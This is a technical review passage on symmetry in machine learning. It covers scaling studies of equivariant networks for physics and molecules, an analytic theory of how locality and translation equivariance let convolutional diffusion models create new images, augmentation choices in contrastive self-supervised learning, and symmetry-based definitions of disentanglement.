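Finished systems differ in many design choices, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of built-in symmetry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared two deliberately similar networks over a range of sizes. The task was to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide in a simulation. Each object's surface was a triangle mesh. The network received the meshes at two moments and predicted the position of every corner at the next, with mean squared error as the loss. If the scene and the direction of gravity are rotated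 together, the correct prediction rotates too.

The two networks were an ordinary transformer and the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Some of the latter's features are blocks of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions or movements and that transform by a fixed rule. Both networks treated each triangle as one item, ignored the order of the items and moved each object as a rigid whole.

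For budgets between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, they trained networks with different numbers of weights N and training items D, and fitted the loss by

L = A/N^α + B/D^β.

Compute C is proportional to N times D, so if N grows as C^a, D grows as C^(1−a). The best split makes both terms fall at the same rate, so aα = (1 − a)β. This gives a = β/(α + β) and a compute exponent of γ = αβ/(α + β).

The compute exponent was 0.268 for the ordinary transformer (95% confidence interval 0.213 to 0.284) and 0.236 for the equivariant one (0.212 to 0.267). Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss to about 54% of its previous value for the ordinary transformer and 58% for the equivariant one. The intervals overlap, so the exponents may be the same. At every budget tested, the equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's. By the fitted law, the ordinary transformer would need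 about 13 times as much compute to match it.

If extrapolated, the two fitted curves would meet near 10^27 operations. That is a hundred million times the largest compute budget tested, so the fit cannot show whether the ordinary transformer would ever catch up.

According to the fitted laws, the two networks should also use extra compute differently. With ten times the compute, an ordinary transformer should have twice as many weights and train on five times as many items, while the equivariant network should have almost five times as many weights and train on about twice as many items.

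A separate experiment held compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million to 200 billion items. The equivariant network's lead grew as the data became scarcer. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer made thousands of passes through the data. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead at equal compute.

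That advantage depends on how one measures compute. Brehmer and colleagues used the theoretical number of operations, but networks with the same number differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. Their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, partly because it consists of many small operations. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold saving in operations, although better software might reduce the slowdown.

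### Four networks and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the exponents themselves differed. They trained four kinds of graph network to predict energies and forces, using each of 34 million molecules from the Open Molecules dataset once. The unconstrained network received the relative positions of neighbouring atoms as plain numbers. EGNN used vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC used only distances and angles, which rotation does not change, but combined up to four atoms at a time. eSEN used tensors up to order 4.

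The table gives the compute exponents they measured and what these imply for the loss.

| Network | Compute exponent | Loss left after ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 40% | 5.6 times |

The confidence intervals are narrow and do not overlap. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies eSEN's advantage over the unconstrained network by 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured hours of training on identical hardware instead of counted operations, to account for the slowness of equivariant layers, and the slopes still became steeper from the unconstrained network to the high-order one. A large difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN also remained on a more varied set of 4 million molecules.

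They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a penalty for errors in predicting the correctly rotated forces on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, a form of data augmentation. The loss fell slightly faster with more data but more slowly with more weights, and the compute exponent did not change. Since each example took six times as much computation, the penalty made the network worse for a given amount of computation.

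Augmentation did help when training made 100 passes over 1% of the molecules. Without it, the unconstrained network overfitted and its loss stopped following a power law. Augmentation brought the exponent back to about 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies of the input barely improved them, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rotations. Averaging removes the error caused by broken symmetry, so most of the error must have another cause, as it did in PET's force predictions. The unconstrained network had largely learned rotational symmetry but was still worse at predicting forces.

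### Why the two studies may disagree

Equivariance lowered the loss by a roughly constant factor in the study of colliding objects, but its benefit grew with scale in the study of molecules. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network can represent free flight and falling with very few features, but needs many ordinary ones to detect collisions precisely. If collisions cause most of the remaining error, equivariance may help little with the part of the task that improves with scale. In molecules, the force on an atom depends on the exact arrangement of its neighbours, so geometric features may stay useful at every level of accuracy.

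The networks differ in more than symmetry, especially in the molecular study. The unconstrained networks had 5 layers and up to 79 million weights, while the eSEN networks had 12 layers and at most 3.7 million. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose the unconstrained network's depth by experiment, since more layers made it worse, but took eSEN's settings from earlier work. GemNet-OC could take in atoms up to 10 ångströms away, compared with 6 for the others. The two transformers in the other study were much more alike.

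All three symmetric networks in the molecular study respect rotations exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The gap between the unconstrained network (0.142) and EGNN (0.173) is much smaller. Raising eSEN's highest tensor order from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent without changing its symmetry. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how much detail a network uses to represent the arrangement of atoms, rather than from symmetry alone.

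PET's results support the view that an exponent measured for one unconstrained design does not carry over to others. If every unconstrained network had an exponent near 0.142, PET should have fallen far behind eSEN on large datasets, but it matched or beat eSEN on most measures. PET processes each atom's neighbours with a transformer, whereas the unconstrained network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averages simple messages from them. When they tried a plain transformer that received raw coordinates and had no built-in neighbourhood structure, it barely learned.

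Both studies are limited by their small scale. No training run on the colliding objects used more than 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 needed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept every network small enough to train on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Neither study tested frame averaging or canonicalisation, which would let researchers compare the same inner network with and without exact symmetry.

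### Why three dimensions are too few

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that existing theory does not explain such large changes in the exponent. Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved that a continuous symmetry raises the data exponent by lowering the dimension of the problem. The molecules in this study have 27 atoms on average and therefore 81 coordinates, or 78 when shifts are ignored. Ignoring rotations removes only three more. For a target with smoothness s = 4, this raises the exponent s/(s + d/2) from 0.093 to 0.096, about 4%. The measured data exponent was 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.75 for eSEN, about 140% higher.

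The relevant dimension may be much smaller than 78, because the force on an atom depends mostly on its close neighbours. But even for an atom with only four neighbours, whose relative positions take 12 numbers to describe, removing three dimensions raises the exponent only from 0.40 to 0.47, or 18%. Counting dimensions also cannot explain why EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN scale so differently, since rotations remove the same three dimensions for each.

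## How locality and translation symmetry make image generators produce new images

The experiments described so far measured how much a symmetry lowers a network's error. For some image generators, researchers can also calculate which individual pictures a network with a given symmetry will produce. A generator generalises when it produces plausible pictures that are not in its training set. This needs explaining because the function that best meets a typical generator's training objective can only copy training pictures.

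### Removing noise in small steps

Many image generators, like AlphaFold 3, are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes each training image x with random noise to give a noisy image

z = √a x + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The network learns to estimate the clean image from z with the smallest squared error. If its estimate is x̂, then (√a x̂ − z)/(1 − a) is the score, the direction in which z becomes more probable most quickly. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps while a rises to 1.

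The best possible estimate is an average of all the training images, each weighted by the probability that z came from it. For training image xₖ this weight is

wₖ ∝ exp(−‖z − √a xₖ‖² / (2(1 − a))),

scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The closest training image has the largest weight, so the next step moves z towards it, which increases its weight further. As the noise level 1 − a falls, the same difference in distance also counts for more. Almost all the weight soon lies on one training image, and the process ends there. A more general argument gives the same result: the exact score reverses the noising process and so restores the distribution it started from, which contains only the training images.

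Trained networks sometimes reproduce training images, but usually don't. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, added a little noise to CIFAR-10 test photographs and removed it in a single step. The trained network returned something close to the test photograph, while the exactly optimal denoiser returned the nearest training photograph. The network therefore produces new images because it doesn't reach the optimum, and a theory has to explain why this failure produces sensible pictures.

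### The best score for a local, equivariant network

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) attribute the failure to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality. Filters are small, so each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation equivariance, which here means that the output at a pixel depends on what its patch contains but not on where the patch is.

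They then derived the function that has the smallest error among all functions with both properties. Its score at pixel i is

sᵢ = Σₚ wₚ (√a p₀ − zᵢ)/(1 − a), with wₚ ∝ exp(−‖Zᵢ − √a p‖² / (2(1 − a))).

The sum runs over every patch p at every position in every training image. zᵢ is the noisy value of pixel i, Zᵢ is the noisy patch around it, and p₀ is the value of the central pixel of p. The term √a p₀ − zᵢ pulls the pixel towards √a p₀, which is the central value scaled down as in the noisy image. Dividing by 1 − a makes the pull stronger as the noise falls. The weight wₚ is the probability that Zᵢ is a noisy version of p, given only the pixels in Zᵢ.

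The exact optimum uses one set of weights for the whole image, but this formula uses a separate set for each pixel, so distant pixels can move towards different training images.

Locality contributes more to novelty than translation equivariance does. With equivariance alone, the best score function produces only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch has to stay in its original position. With both, it can combine patches and place them anywhere in the image.

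### A mosaic from two training images

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A smaller version has six pixels in a ring, with black as −1 and white as +1. Each patch is a pixel and its two neighbours. The weight on the white patch is 1/(1 + exp(−2√a S/(1 − a))), where S is the sum of the noisy values in the patch. For the exact optimum, S is the sum over all six pixels, which is −0.3 here. The table gives the weights at a = 0.5.

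| Pixel | Noisy value | Sum over its patch | Weight on white, local | Weight on white, exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 85% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 99.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 7% | 30% |
| 5 | −1.0 | −2.4 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 6 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 9% | 30% |

The exact optimum moves every pixel towards black and ends at the black training image. The local score moves the first three pixels to white and the last three to black, which gives an image that is not in the training set.

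Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the patch around it. With the all-black and all-white training images and 3 by 3 patches, each pixel must have the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, because a white pixel at the edge of its stripe has six white pixels and three black ones in its patch. There are 4,870,846 such patterns for a 32 by 32 image whose edges wrap around, counting the two training images. Many patterns without stripes also meet the condition.

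### Predicting what trained networks draw

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. They used two convolutional networks without attention, a small ResNet and a larger U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions. The datasets were CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (clothes), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (faces). The table gives the median r² over 100 images for both the formula and the exact optimum, where 1 is a perfect match.

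| Images | ResNet, formula | ResNet, exact optimum | U-Net, formula | U-Net, exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The formula has no trained weights, but it has one calibrated parameter, the width of the patch. At each noise level, Kamb and Ganguli chose the width at which the formula best matched the predictions of the same network it is supposed to predict. The width shrinks during generation and ends at 3 pixels, and the theory does not explain the shape of this curve. Still, one width per noise level cannot encode the details of 100 different pictures, so the match on individual images is strong evidence for the mechanism.

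The match also depends on how many steps the networks take to generate an image. They took 150 steps for the results in the table, while the formula took 20. When the ResNet also took 20 steps, its r² on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the drop.

The weights show which training patches contributed to each pixel, so *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses them to trace generated images back to training data without retraining the model or using its gradients.

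### Where the networks break translation symmetry

Most convolutional networks treat the area outside an image as zeros, so a patch that overlaps the border contains information about its position. For their tests, Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the formula to match edge patches only with edge patches at the same distance from the border, and corner patches only with patches from the same corner. When the image edges wrapped around instead, removing the borders, both the formula and the network trained on MNIST digits produced textures more often than separate digits.

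The U-Net trained on faces broke the translation symmetry completely. A version of the formula with locality but no equivariance predicted its images better, with a median r² of 0.90 instead of 0.85. Each output pixel of the U-Net can depend on the entire image, including the border, so the network can use information about the pixel's position. This helps with faces because eyes and mouths always appear in about the same place. In the ResNet, an output pixel depends on at most 17 by 17 input pixels, which is too few to determine the position of a pixel near the centre, and its faces were less structured.

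Some designers now supply pixel positions directly. *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a patch-based generator the coordinates of every pixel, because shifting its images changes their distribution.

### Three-legged trousers

Diffusion models are known for drawing hands with too many fingers. The networks trained on FashionMNIST made similar errors, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula predicted these errors from the same noise. In roughly the last third of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere. Every patch of the result looks like a patch of real trousers, even when the number of legs is wrong.

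Locality limits how far information can travel in a single step, but over many steps it can pass from one patch to the next, so distant pixels can become related. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) derives a simple equation, similar to the one for Brownian motion, for how the statistical dependence between two pixels grows during the early, noisy steps. The equation's predictions agreed with results from small convolutional models trained on a toy grid and on MNIST.

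### With attention, the match is weaker

Attention layers let distant parts of an image affect each other in a single step, which violates the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula's images with those of a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, and found a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for the exact optimum. In the largest group of images, the network's picture resembled the formula's mosaic but contained a more coherent object, often with a clearer outline and a smoother background. The network's other pictures were either as incoherent as the mosaic or coherent but visibly different from it. The theory does not explain how attention produces the coherent objects.

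The idea of locality might extend beyond pixels. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) studies generators whose images are conditioned on an input such as a label. It proves that if a distribution is compositional in a precise sense, each part of the score depends on only some of the pixels and conditions. The theory also applies to abstract features such as style and content, but only if the distribution has this structure.

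### Does locality come from the network or from the data?

Each output pixel of the U-Net can depend on the whole image, yet the network's calibrated patches shrink to 3 by 3, so small filters alone cannot explain its locality. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) also found a bias towards local information in various pre-trained diffusion models. Lukoianov and colleagues argue that this bias comes from correlations between pixels in the training images.

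Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that computes only weighted sums of pixels. The filter splits a noisy image into the principal components of the training images, which are patterns that vary independently across those images. It multiplies a component with variance λ² by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance, so it keeps strong patterns and suppresses weak ones.

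Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise also has variance 1, the filter estimates the first pixel by giving a weight of 0.37 to that pixel and 0.28 to its neighbour. If the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, so the neighbour hardly matters. In photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the region that affects each output pixel shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this pattern.

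In experiments that support the argument, Lukoianov and colleagues found that a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, whose attention covers the whole image, depended on similar regions when trained on CIFAR-10, and that both resembled the Wiener filter. On centred faces, the regions varied with position and followed long-range correlations, such as those between the two eyes. In the most direct test, the researchers added a faint W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 training image, which made the pixels under the W vary together. A U-Net trained on these images came to depend on a W-shaped region at low noise.

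They also replaced the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the data's correlations. The table compares how well each method predicted the output of a trained U-Net without attention. The last row shows how well a second U-Net, trained from a different random start, matched that output, which indicates how much of the output is predictable.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | MNIST |
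|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula with regions from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These r² values cannot be compared with Kamb and Ganguli's because the networks differ and this version of r² can be negative. Of the three formulas in the table, the one that uses regions from the data gives the best predictions, but the second network's are still much better, especially on MNIST.

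The new formula has no translation symmetry. Adding it made the calculation slower without improving the predictions. Equivariance mattered more in Kamb and Ganguli's results, at least for the ResNet, where it raised the median r² from 0.82 to 0.94 on MNIST and from 0.90 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. It made no difference for the U-Net with attention.

The W experiment is good evidence that convolution does not force a U-Net to be local, but an inductive bias is still needed. The exact optimum fits the same training images, with the same correlations, and memorises them. The Wiener filter avoids this only because it is restricted to weighted sums, so the data-based account still has to explain why a network that could compute more complicated functions behaves much like a linear filter. The architecture can also set a hard limit. In the ResNet, an output pixel cannot depend on anything outside its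 17 by 17 region.

Later work has not settled how much each factor contributes. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) accepts the data-based account and hides parts of the images during training to weaken correlations caused by too few samples. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats the architecture and the training algorithm as complementary, with the architecture determining which functions are available and training selecting one of them. It studies only U-Nets, on the grounds that a controlled comparison of architectures is delicate.

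## Invariance taught by the training objective

Unlike the data augmentation described above, self-supervised learning needs no labels, because it derives the training signal from the data. In a common form for images, a program makes two randomly altered versions, or views, of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours. It then trains a network to give the two views similar representations, which teaches the network invariance to these alterations.

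### The contrastive loss and collapse

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a simple method of this kind. Each training step takes N photographs and makes two views of each. A network computes a representation of every view, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns it into a vector z. If i and j are views of the same photograph, the loss for the pair is

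−log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ] = −sᵢⱼ/τ + log Σ_{k≠i} exp(sᵢₖ/τ).

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between zᵢ and zⱼ, the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The term −sᵢⱼ/τ falls as the two views of one photograph become more alike. The logarithm falls as view i becomes less like the rest of the batch, and the views most similar to view i contribute most to it.

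Without the logarithmic term, the network could reach the lowest possible loss by giving every photograph the same vector. This failure is called collapse, and it leaves the vectors perfectly invariant but with no information about the photographs. With two photographs, two views of each, and τ = 0.5, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10, if all four vectors are identical. If matching views coincide, the loss is 0.24 when the two photographs' vectors are at right angles and 0.04 when they point in opposite directions.

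Comparing a photograph with others works best when there are many others. SimCLR's largest batches had 8,192 photographs, which gave each pair 16,382 views to differ from. BYOL, which *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning Using Lightweight Architectures* (2021) describes, uses no such negative examples. It trains one network to predict, from one view of a photograph, a second network's output for another view. The second network is not trained directly, and its weights slowly follow those of the first. A constant output would give BYOL a loss of zero, so the loss does not rule out collapse, but in practice training usually avoids it.

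Other methods constrain the statistics of the outputs. Barlow Twins, for example, requires each output number to correlate perfectly across the two views and not at all with the other output numbers. A constant output cannot meet this requirement because it doesn't vary.

*LeJEPA* (2025) goes further and pushes the outputs towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with equal spread in every direction. The paper proves that this distribution minimises the worst-case error when the later task is unknown, and reports tests on more than 60 architectures, without a second network. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that the trained features do not have this distribution. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but training two views to agree makes length depend on direction. Their regulariser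 constrains length and direction separately, without requiring them to be independent. It matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. An exact Gaussian is therefore not needed to prevent collapse.

### Choosing what the network should ignore

None of these methods determines which changes should leave the representation unchanged. Chen and colleagues studied this choice in 2020 by training networks with different augmentations, then freezing each network and training a linear classifier on its representation with ImageNet labels. No single augmentation gave good representations, even though the networks could match the views almost perfectly. The best pair was cropping and colour distortion. They suggest that colour distortion helps because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a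 network trained only on crops can match them by colour without detecting any object.

Strengthening the colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. Together, the same changes lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%. Colour distortion therefore helps here partly by making the matching task harder, not only because colour is irrelevant to the classes.

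The representation also keeps much of the information that the loss trains the network to discard. Designers remove the projection head after training and use the layer before it, which was more than ten points more accurate than the head's output. In one test, Chen and colleagues added quarter-turns to the augmentations and found that most of the invariance was in the head. A classifier trained to tell how far a photograph had been turned was right 67.6% of the time from the layer before the head and 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where chance is 25%.

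Later methods also use prediction. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of the same photograph, and to predict the copy's output for hidden patches. V-JEPA 2, also from Meta in 2025, hides regions of a video and predicts their representation from the visible part. Because the network does not have to predict pixels, it can leave out details that the visible part does not determine, such as the exact motion of leaves. The designer no longer has to list every irrelevant change, but still chooses what to hide. LeJEPA prevents collapse in a different way, but its users still have to choose the views.

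### Colour matters more for flowers than for dogs

Choosing an augmentation means assuming that some difference doesn't matter, which can be true for one task and false for another. A dog may be black or brown, but colour often separates one species of flower from another. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that invariance to colour generally helped with broad animal classes but harmed many classes of flowers and birds. Invariance to rotation helped with some flowers but could harm animals. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the same reversal.

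Xiao and colleagues trained a network with several output heads. One head was invariant to changes of colour, rotation and texture, and each of the others remained sensitive to one of the three. A linear classifier using only the fully invariant head scored 78.5% on 100 ImageNet classes and 38.5% on a collection of 1,010 species. Adding the colour-sensitive head raised these scores by 1.2 and 4.4 points respectively. Part of the gain may come simply from having more features. On the species, the full method scored 45.9% and a baseline whose extra heads were all fully invariant scored 43.4%, so 2.5 points is a fairer estimate of the benefit of keeping the information that full invariance discards.

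In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) measured which invariances each kind of augmentation teaches. They trained three copies of the same network on ImageNet, each with different augmentations, and computed the cosine similarity between representations before and after a change. A value of 1 means complete invariance. The hue and rotation columns come from digitally altered photographs, and the other two from real photographs of objects and textures.

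| Augmentations in training | Hue | Rotation | Viewpoint | Colour of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Colour changes, greyscale, blur | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| All of these | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The invariances carried over to real changes in viewpoint and lighting. They also extended to changes that were not used in training, such as rotation. The network trained on colour changes kept spatial information and worked best for estimating an object's pose, while networks trained on crops and flips or on the full set of changes worked best for recognition. Joining the representations of the two specialised networks gave good results on all the tasks.

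*Feature Dropout* (2022) uses this kind of conflict to question whether invariance explains the success of augmentation at all. If designers wanted invariance to colour, they could guarantee it by converting every photograph to greyscale, but they don't because many tasks need colour. This fits the finding that colour distortion blocks a shortcut during training while the layer before the head keeps much of the colour information.

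### Asking features to change predictably

A network can also be trained for equivariance instead of invariance. *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Dangovski, Jing and colleagues, 2021) adds a second task to SimCLR. The method rotates a view by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and a small network predicts the angle from the representation. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus λ times the prediction loss, with λ = 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

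Plain SimCLR scored 92.0% on CIFAR-10. Adding the four rotations as augmentations, which trains the network to be invariant to them, lowered the score to 86.3%, but training it to predict the rotation raised the score to 94.1%. On ImageNet, the gain from predicting rotations was much smaller, from 71.9% to 72.5% after 800 passes through the data. Prediction also worked better than invariance for vertical flips, inverted colours and images cut into four shuffled pieces. Invariance worked better for horizontal flips and greyscale.

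Dangovski and colleagues observe that predicting a transformation helps when it disturbs the usual appearance of the data. One plausible reason is that to tell whether a dog is upside down, a network has to detect its head and legs. Predicting transformations can help even when they don't change the correct answer. In a test on materials that control light, the target quantity was exactly invariant to the transformations, yet features sensitive to them gave slightly lower errors (3.09% instead of 3.12% on one dataset). Equivariant layers before an invariant output showed the same advantage earlier.

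Predicting the angle only requires that the angle be recoverable, which is weaker than equivariance. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) asks for more. Each augmentation a should rotate or reflect the whole space of representations in the same way for every image. Such a transformation preserves the inner product of any two vectors, so the loss penalises

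[f(a(x))·f(a(x′)) − f(x)·f(x′)]²

for pairs of images x and x′. A constant output also makes this zero, so the method adds a contrastive loss to prevent collapse.

*Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023) splits the representation into an invariant part and an equivariant part. When the training covered changes of colour as well as rotation, classifiers could predict the colour from the representation almost perfectly, but object classification and rotation prediction became slightly worse.

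### Separate parts for separate factors

Researchers have long hoped to go further and learn disentangled representations, in which each factor, such as position, size or colour, has its own part. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement using symmetry groups. Suppose the transformations of the world form a group G that splits into subgroups G₁, …, Gₙ, so that each transformation combines one member from each subgroup, and members of different subgroups can be applied in any order. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it is equivariant and consists of parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that transformations in Gᵢ change only Zᵢ. This wording of the condition on the parts follows *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019).

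For a coloured disc on a screen, the subgroups could be horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and changes of hue. The part of the representation for one subgroup may need more than one number. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) studies a stricter version of the definition in which every transformation must act as a matrix. Because hues form a circle, a hue at angle h can then be represented as (cos h, sin h), and changing the hue rotates this vector.

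Rotations in three dimensions show why this definition is needed. An object's orientation cannot be split into three parts, one for each axis, so that a turn about an axis changes only that axis's part. If it could, the order of the turns would not matter, but it does. If an arrow points up, a quarter-turn about the left–right axis lays it front to back, and a quarter-turn about the front–back axis then only spins it about its own length. In the opposite order, the arrow ends up lying left to right. The group of rotations in three dimensions cannot be split into smaller independent groups, so the definition keeps orientation as a single part with several dimensions, like the vectors in NequIP. Orientation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

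Even a group that splits may split in more than one way, so someone has to choose the decomposition. Shifts in the plane, for example, split into horizontal and vertical shifts, but equally into shifts along the two diagonals.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that unlabelled data cannot determine this choice. If d independent factors z generate the images, with d at least 2, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

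The proof is easiest to follow with two independent standard normal factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂. Rotating the plane by 45° gives two new variables, u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal. One program could draw images from size and brightness, and another could draw the same images, equally often, from u ("large and bright") and v ("small and bright"). No amount of data can distinguish the two programs. But a representation that separates size from brightness mixes u with v, so, as Locatello puts it in the thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), a representation that is disentangled for one program must be entangled for the other. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a normal variable, rotates, and converts back.

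Under the theorem, disentanglement is possible, but it needs an inductive bias or some supervision. The accompanying experiments suggest that the biases of the methods then in use were not enough. Locatello and colleagues could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels, and more disentanglement did not seem to reduce the data needed for later tasks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

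### What paired views can recover

Paired views supply some of the missing information. Suppose each pair of images shows the same size at two brightnesses. Then z₁ is the same in both images, while u and v change, so the pairs rule out the alternative program.

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They divide the latent variables behind an image into content c, which both views share, and style s, which can differ. The encoder g minimises

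E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x′ are the two views and the entropy H is largest when the outputs fill their allowed range evenly. Roughly speaking, the contrastive loss approaches this form when there are many negative examples. Under the following assumptions, g(x) contains all of the content and none of the style:

1. A smooth, one-to-one function produces each image from its content and style.
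2. Content and style have a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere.
3. The content is exactly the same in both views.
4. Every style variable changes in some of the pairs, and can change by any small amount.
5. The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, and training finds the best possible encoder with unlimited data.

The result holds even when style depends on content, as when grass often appears behind cows. It guarantees only that the content can be recovered as a block, so content factors such as size and shape may remain mixed together.

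Several assumptions fail for photographs. A crop can cut out the object, so the two views need not share it. Flips and conversion to greyscale are all-or-nothing changes rather than small ones. The background often stays recognisable in both crops and then counts as content. Images also do not determine their latent variables, because objects hide one another. *Feature Dropout* points out that strong brightness changes can also turn photographs of different classes into the same black or white image. Nobody knows the number of content variables in a collection of photographs.

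The theorem also defines content as whatever the augmentations do not change. If they change colour, then the colour of a flower is style, and an encoder that satisfies the theorem has to discard it. The proof guarantees that the network learns to keep the information the designer chose to preserve, whether or not that choice suits the task.

### The same picture from very different internals

A network's outputs can also have the right symmetry while its internal representation lacks that symmetry. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so every internal unit also produces a picture that a person can inspect.

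One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of 15 to use as parents. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that generated the pictures. For the other, Kumar and colleagues arranged the same network in layers, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull picture. The two networks' pictures look identical.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's internal pictures are an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final output. Changing a single weight of the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, whereas such changes only distort the picture in the trained network. The contrast also held for random directions in the space of weights and for a different choice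 of axes for the internal features, so it does not come merely from looking at single units. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same difference for a picture of a butterfly.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it uses separate mechanisms where one could capture the regularity, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models, and that this harms generalisation where training data are sparse.

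The skull experiment doesn't test that last claim. The network trained on every pixel of the picture, so there were no unseen inputs, and the experiment shows only how the picture changes when the weights change. The evolved skull is also an exceptional result that people selected over many generations, partly because they like symmetry.

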